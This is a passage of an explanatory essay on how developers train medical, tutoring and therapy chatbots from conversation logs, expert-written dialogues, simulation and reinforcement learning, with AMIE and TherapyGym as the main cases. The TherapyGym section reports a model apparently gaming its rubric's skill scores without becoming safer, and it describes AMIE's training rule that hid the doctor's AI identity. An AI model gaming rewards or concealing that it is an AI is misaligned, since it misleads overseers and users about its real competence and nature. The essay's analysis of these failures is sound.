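Deleting poor conversations also removes what a model could learn from them about difficult clients. A developer can instead keep every conversation and add a label to the input, such as "good outcome" or "poor outcome". The model learns which replies tend to follow each label. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies the "good outcome" label.

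With unlimited data, labelling conversations by outcome would lead to the same behaviour as filtering them. After a "good outcome" label, the model would ask about risk 41% of the time in the first version of the worked example and only 26% in the second, so labels do not remove confounding. They help when data is limited, because the model can still learn from the poor conversations what they share with the good ones.

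In 2023 Korbak and colleagues compared filtering, weighting and labelling as ways to train small language models from scratch to produce less toxic text, fewer personal details and better-formatted code. Labelling gave the best overall balance between avoiding these faults and keeping the models' general abilities.

A newer version of the idea uses an instruction to describe the fault. In 2025 Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of unwanted behaviour, adding an instruction that asked for it. When they removed the instruction after training, the models showed much less of the behaviour than models trained on the same examples without it. This fits the earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in the examples had requested the code for a class.

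A tutoring company could use the same method by adding "Give away the answer too early" to the input wherever a tutor did so. This could make the model less likely to learn that habit as normal tutoring.

Neither experiment used practitioner logs, and direct comparisons of labelling and deletion on such logs are hard to find. The closest case is the support assistant in *Generative AI at Work*, whose training conversations were labelled for success, but the study did not compare it with a model trained only on successful conversations.

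Labelling also leaves the poor behaviour in the model, and a user's message that resembles the label might trigger it. The labels are accurate only if someone finds the faults. If nobody notices an omission, the conversation gets a "good" label and the model learns the omission as good practice.

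## Expert-written dialogues, simulation and reinforcement learning

Selecting and weighting logs changes how often a model gives the replies recorded in them, but it can't add new ones. An archive of in-person visits, for example, will rarely contain "I can't listen to your chest here". A developer who needs such replies can pay experts to write them, generate them in simulated conversations, or let the model try different replies and score the results.

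### Paying experts to write conversations

An expert who writes both sides of a conversation controls everything in it. The writer can include an emergency that a clinic sees once a year, leave out remarks that depend on a physical examination, and have the chatbot say that it is a machine. The text also contains no client's secrets unless the writer borrows from a real case.

Therabot's first two versions failed. Switching to written dialogues solved the problem, but the whole project has taken more than 100,000 hours of work. Google used much less expert writing. Tu and colleagues list the expert-written material for the first AMIE as 65 summaries of medical notes, answers to 64 health questions and worked reasoning for 191 exam questions.

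The expert also has to invent the client, who will raise only the difficulties that the expert thought of. Hiring someone else to play the client doesn't necessarily help. Google's LearnLM team got noisy data from contractors posing as students. One likely reason is that a contractor who already understands fractions has to guess what a confused pupil would say, and has nothing to gain from a good explanation.

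LearnLM's team later put a description of the desired teaching behaviour before its training conversations, so that the model would learn to follow whatever instructions a teacher wrote. Each conversation then only has to match its description, and nobody has to decide whether it shows ideal tutoring. A conversation in which the tutor gives the answer straight away is a good example if the description specifies that.

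### AMIE's two loops

Simulation costs far less per conversation. To build one for AMIE, Google started with a disease, retrieved 60 web passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment, and filtered out the irrelevant ones. AMIE wrote a patient's history from the rest, then played four roles:

| Role | Task |
| --- | --- |
| Patient | Answer the doctor honestly, using the written history |
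| Doctor | Find out what is wrong, starting with no information and asking at most two questions a turn |
| Moderator | Decide when the conversation has ended |
| Critic | Tell the doctor how to improve, knowing the correct diagnosis |

In the inner loop, the doctor twice restarted the conversation with the same patient, using the critic's comments. In the outer loop, Google fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations, the recorded visits and other medical material. The new AMIE then played all four roles in the next round. Each round produced four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones, or 11,686 in total.

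These conversations averaged 21 turns, compared with about 150 in a recorded visit. Google sampled about three of the doctor's turns from each conversation for AMIE to imitate. The recorded visits therefore supplied about 267,000 replies, and each round of simulation supplied about 35,000. AMIE also trained on patients' turns because it had to play the patient.

The loops gave AMIE practice with diseases that the recorded visits rarely or never covered. An automatic judge also rated the conversations that followed the critic's feedback higher than the first attempts. But Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the critic could improve a conversation only as far as they could describe a good one in its instructions.

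The critic also brings back the problem of hidden information. It has access to the diagnosis and steers the doctor's questions towards it, and on the second and third attempts the doctor can read its earlier conversation with the same patient. A model trained on these attempts could learn to ask about a rare disease when nothing the patient has said points to it.

Another of the critic's rules was that replies should not reveal that the doctor was an AI chatbot. This suited Google's experiment, where patient actors were not supposed to know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. But the rule also shaped the training conversations, so the model could keep hiding that it is an AI after the experiment ended. A company that turned such a model into a product would have to train it to say that it is an AI.

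### AMIE and physicians, 2024 to 2026

In Google's 2024 comparison, patient actors played 149 cases by text chat, each once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. They stayed about as accurate when AMIE worked from the physicians' conversations instead of its own, so its diagnostic advantage seems to have come from interpreting patients' answers. AMIE only matched the physicians at getting information out of patients, the skill that recorded visits should teach best.

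Text chat put the physicians at a disadvantage because few of them consult that way. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have looked like extra care. The actors probably described their symptoms more clearly than most patients would.

The 2025 version of AMIE kept the recorded visits and the simulations and added reinforcement learning. Palepu and colleagues trained a reward model on choices that people and language models made between pairs of replies, then used its scores to train AMIE. In a test with 21 physicians and cases that ran over three visits, AMIE's treatment plans were at least as good as the physicians'. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the journal version, adds that AMIE's plans were more appropriate at the first visit but that the physicians' plans matched them at later visits.

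*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients. While a physician watched, 100 adults in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October.

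AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases the researchers could follow up, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Evaluators who did not know the source rated its plans about as appropriate and safe as the physicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

These figures may overstate AMIE's performance. The treating physicians received its transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to score it. The study also excluded mental health complaints and had no comparison group.

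*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, which can now talk by video, with ten physicians on 100 acted cases. Evaluators rated AMIE as good as or better than the physicians at taking a history, diagnosis, treatment and physical observation. The actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, even though the physicians had to keep their cameras off.

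### What simulated clients get wrong

Whether synthetic conversations can replace real ones depends partly on the test. In the MentalChat16K experiment, models trained on GPT-3.5's synthetic pairs usually beat models trained on real coaching sessions, but the test consisted of single questions, which suited GPT-3.5's neat answers. It did not measure how a model handles a client who changes the subject halfway through. AMIE was trained on both real and simulated conversations, so we can't tell from its comparison with physicians what either kind contributed.

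Simulated clients tend to cooperate too much. AMIE's simulated patients answered honestly, and their conversations had to reach a diagnosis and a plan. In the Boston clinic, two of the 114 people who began a chat with AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. A simulated patient has a second, unstated reason for coming only if someone writes one into the history. Tu and colleagues also found that their simulated patients lacked the full range of real people's backgrounds, personalities and motives.

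Huang and colleagues instructed the simulated patients in TherapyGym, a system for training and testing therapy chatbots, to be hesitant and to reveal deeper concerns gradually. A person who read 40 of the conversations still matched every one to the correct profile from a list of ten. This shows that the simulator followed its profiles, but it may also mean that a simulated patient reveals in ten turns what a real client would take weeks to say.

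Text is also a poor way to simulate what a practitioner would see. While developing the video system, Nagda and colleagues gave AMIE captions such as one describing a patient who presses on the lower right abdomen and winces. Noticing the wince is part of the skill in a real consultation, but here it was already written in the caption, so the team tested perception separately with audio and video clips.

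### How a reward can favour a rare reply

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to ask about risk roughly as often as the practitioners did. Suppose a judge instead gives each of the model's replies one point if it asks and none if it doesn't. A model that asks with probability $q$ then has an average score of

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$$

The score is highest when the model always asks, and this would be just as true if only 1% of practitioners had asked.

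In practice, the model has to produce the reply before a judge can reward it. Huang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the program compares each attempt's reward, $R_k$, with the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely. If one reply in a group of four includes a question about risk, $A_k$ is about 1.7 for that reply and −0.6 for each of the others. If none of the four includes it, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the model includes the question in 5% of its replies, about 19% of such groups will contain it at least once. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of groups will, and the question could take a very long time to appear in training.

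Even poor logs can help here. Imitating an archive in which a few therapists ask could raise how often the model asks from almost zero to a few per cent, and rewarding it for asking could then raise the rate much further. Yang and colleagues trained their English tutor by imitation first and then with rewards.

### TherapyGym's reward

TherapyGym applies this to whole conversations. Qwen3-4B plays the therapist, a small Gemma model plays the patient, and Claude 3.7 scores the ten-turn conversation on CBT skills. With equal weight for each skill, the reward for a conversation $d$ is

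$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{\text{skill}_i(d)}{6} - 0.1 \times F(d)$$

Each skill score runs from 0 to 6. $F$ counts safety failures of four kinds: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a serious difficulty in coping with daily life. The nine skills do not include guided discovery or the use of CBT techniques.

Training used 17,920 conversations based on a pool of 13,093 patient profiles, which a model had expanded from 106. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at about $700, most of it for Claude's judgements.

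Two CBT practitioners then rated conversations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Huang and colleagues had reported the rise as 0.10 to 0.60 in a February 2026 preprint.) Both practitioners were co-authors, but an outside clinician who rated 20 conversations found a similar improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69. The model also improved when tested with two other patient simulators that it had not trained with.

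According to the practitioners, the average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. They found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations, down from 50%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is far too high for a product.

### High scores without better help

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns the reward. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty, the trained model's average skill score, as graded by Claude, still rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but its safety failure rate went from 38% to 43%. They suggest that the model had learned to game the skill scores. The increase in safety failures is small enough to be chance, so a more cautious reading is that the model became much more skilful by the rubric without becoming any safer.

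The size of the penalty is hard to judge. Under the formula as written, ignoring a suicidal client lowers the model's reward as much as losing 0.6 of a point on one skill. But an appendix describes the reward as an average of the skills, which would make the same failure equivalent to losing 5.4 points on one skill. Larger penalties made training unstable.

The safety judge also makes mistakes. It caught 86% of the failures that experts marked, but experts had marked fewer than half of the failures it flagged. False alarms are acceptable in screening if the judge misses few real failures. But if the judge's ratings are used as a reward, false alarms penalise harmless replies, and a model could learn to avoid the penalty by raising the subject of crisis with everyone.

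Superficial changes to the therapist's turns don't seem to raise a conversation's score. Huang and colleagues inserted CBT phrases into these turns in 320 conversations, more than tripling the number of such phrases, and the average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the turns longer didn't raise the score either.

A model can also use therapeutic techniques correctly when the client needs something else. Suppose a woman writes that she can't face work since her mother died. Within five replies, the model agrees an agenda, identifies an unhelpful thought, asks for feedback and sets homework. It would score well on several skills, though she may have needed someone to listen. A real client can close the app, but a simulated one will continue to the tenth turn regardless. Even among human therapists, fidelity to the treatment method hardly predicts clients' improvement, so a higher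 score is weak evidence that the model would help.

### Whether good instructions are enough

Polygence and SonderMind both argue, from their own experience of prompting, that instructions can't turn a general model into a good practitioner. The argument is strongest for skills that nobody can write down. It is consistent with the video study, in which physicians kept their lead in rapport, but that study did not test whether training on logs would close the gap.

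AMIE itself provides the most striking evidence against them. Google trained the early versions on recorded visits, but Brodeur and colleagues built the one that met real patients on Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". This version moved through five stages, from intake to wrap-up, each with its own prompts, and kept a running summary of the patient, the possible diagnoses and the questions still to be asked. The team refined the prompts using clinicians' feedback and simulated patients.

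Instructions are also easier to move to another model. After 50 conversations, AMIE was responding too slowly, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a fine-tuned system, they would have had to train the second model too.

The clinic study had no fine-tuned AMIE for comparison, so it shows that a system can work without logs, but not whether logs would have improved it. Polygence's prompted tutor, PolyPilot, also proceeded in stages but failed. It used older models, which may explain the different result. Medical history-taking also has an explicit structure that doctors learn in medical school, so it is easier to describe in a prompt than the timing of a hint.

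Two tests in 2026 compared the approaches directly. Huang and colleagues started from the same Qwen3-4B model each time and scored the results on all eleven CBT skills.

| Method | What the model learned from | Average skill score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A two-sentence prompt | 0.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human therapists' recorded turns | 0.14 |
| Preference training | The better and worse of its own conversations | 0.31 |
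| Prompt optimisation | A prompt improved with the judge's feedback | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning | The judge's scores for its own conversations | 0.61 |

A better prompt more than doubled the score without changing the model's weights, while fine-tuning on therapists' transcripts lowered it. But the last three methods learned from the same judge that gave the final scores, and the fine-tuned model did not. The test also used only one small model and unselected transcripts of spoken therapy. It is good evidence against fine-tuning on such transcripts alone, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning on a better selection of them before reinforcement learning.

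The other test comes from Chinese hospitals. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, worked with patients, health workers, doctors and administrators to design PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. In a simulated comparison, the co-designed version made better clinical decisions than the same model further fine-tuned on local medical dialogues, so the team chose it for a trial.

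Tao and colleagues argue that a model trained on local dialogues can learn the shortcuts and biases of an overstretched health system. In their trial of 2,069 patients, consultations without PreA lasted an average of 4.4 minutes, and doctors with so little time probably skip questions they would otherwise ask. With PreA, consultations were 28.7% shorter, and patients found communication easier. The trial did not include the fine-tuned version, so these benefits are not evidence about training on logs. The result may not apply to Polygence, whose tutors have almost an hour per session.

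The case against training on logs is therefore stronger in medical history-taking than in tutoring, where there is no comparable test. In therapy, the direct evidence is against plain imitation, but SonderMind trains on techniques extracted from sessions, an approach Huang and colleagues did not try.

### Training on logs and testing with them

A developer who decides not to train on logs can still use them to test a model. A few hundred well-chosen conversations may be enough, and the clients' words never enter the model's weights. The developer still needs permission to use the records and must keep them secure.

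Researchers can use logs to check the judge as well as the model. Given one high-quality and one low-quality session from the demonstration videos, Huang and colleagues' Claude judge would score the better one higher about 93% of the time, though ordinary sessions would be harder to tell apart.

Other records can supply the answers that a conversation lacks. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from patients' charts eight weeks after the visit. Tao and colleagues compared the diagnoses in PreA's reports with those in specialists' notes. They agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed outright in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. Missing information can therefore distort a test as well as a training set. For example, a model that asks about an allergy may look worse than a doctor who had already read about it in the chart.

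For tutoring or therapy, a developer could show a model each conversation up to a certain point and ask experienced practitioners to compare its reply with the original practitioner's, without telling them which is which. The developer must keep these clients out of the training data, or the model may reproduce a reply it memorized. This method tests only one reply at a time, because the client's next message in the log responds to the practitioner's reply, not the model's. To test how the conversation would continue after the model's reply, the developer needs a simulated or real client.
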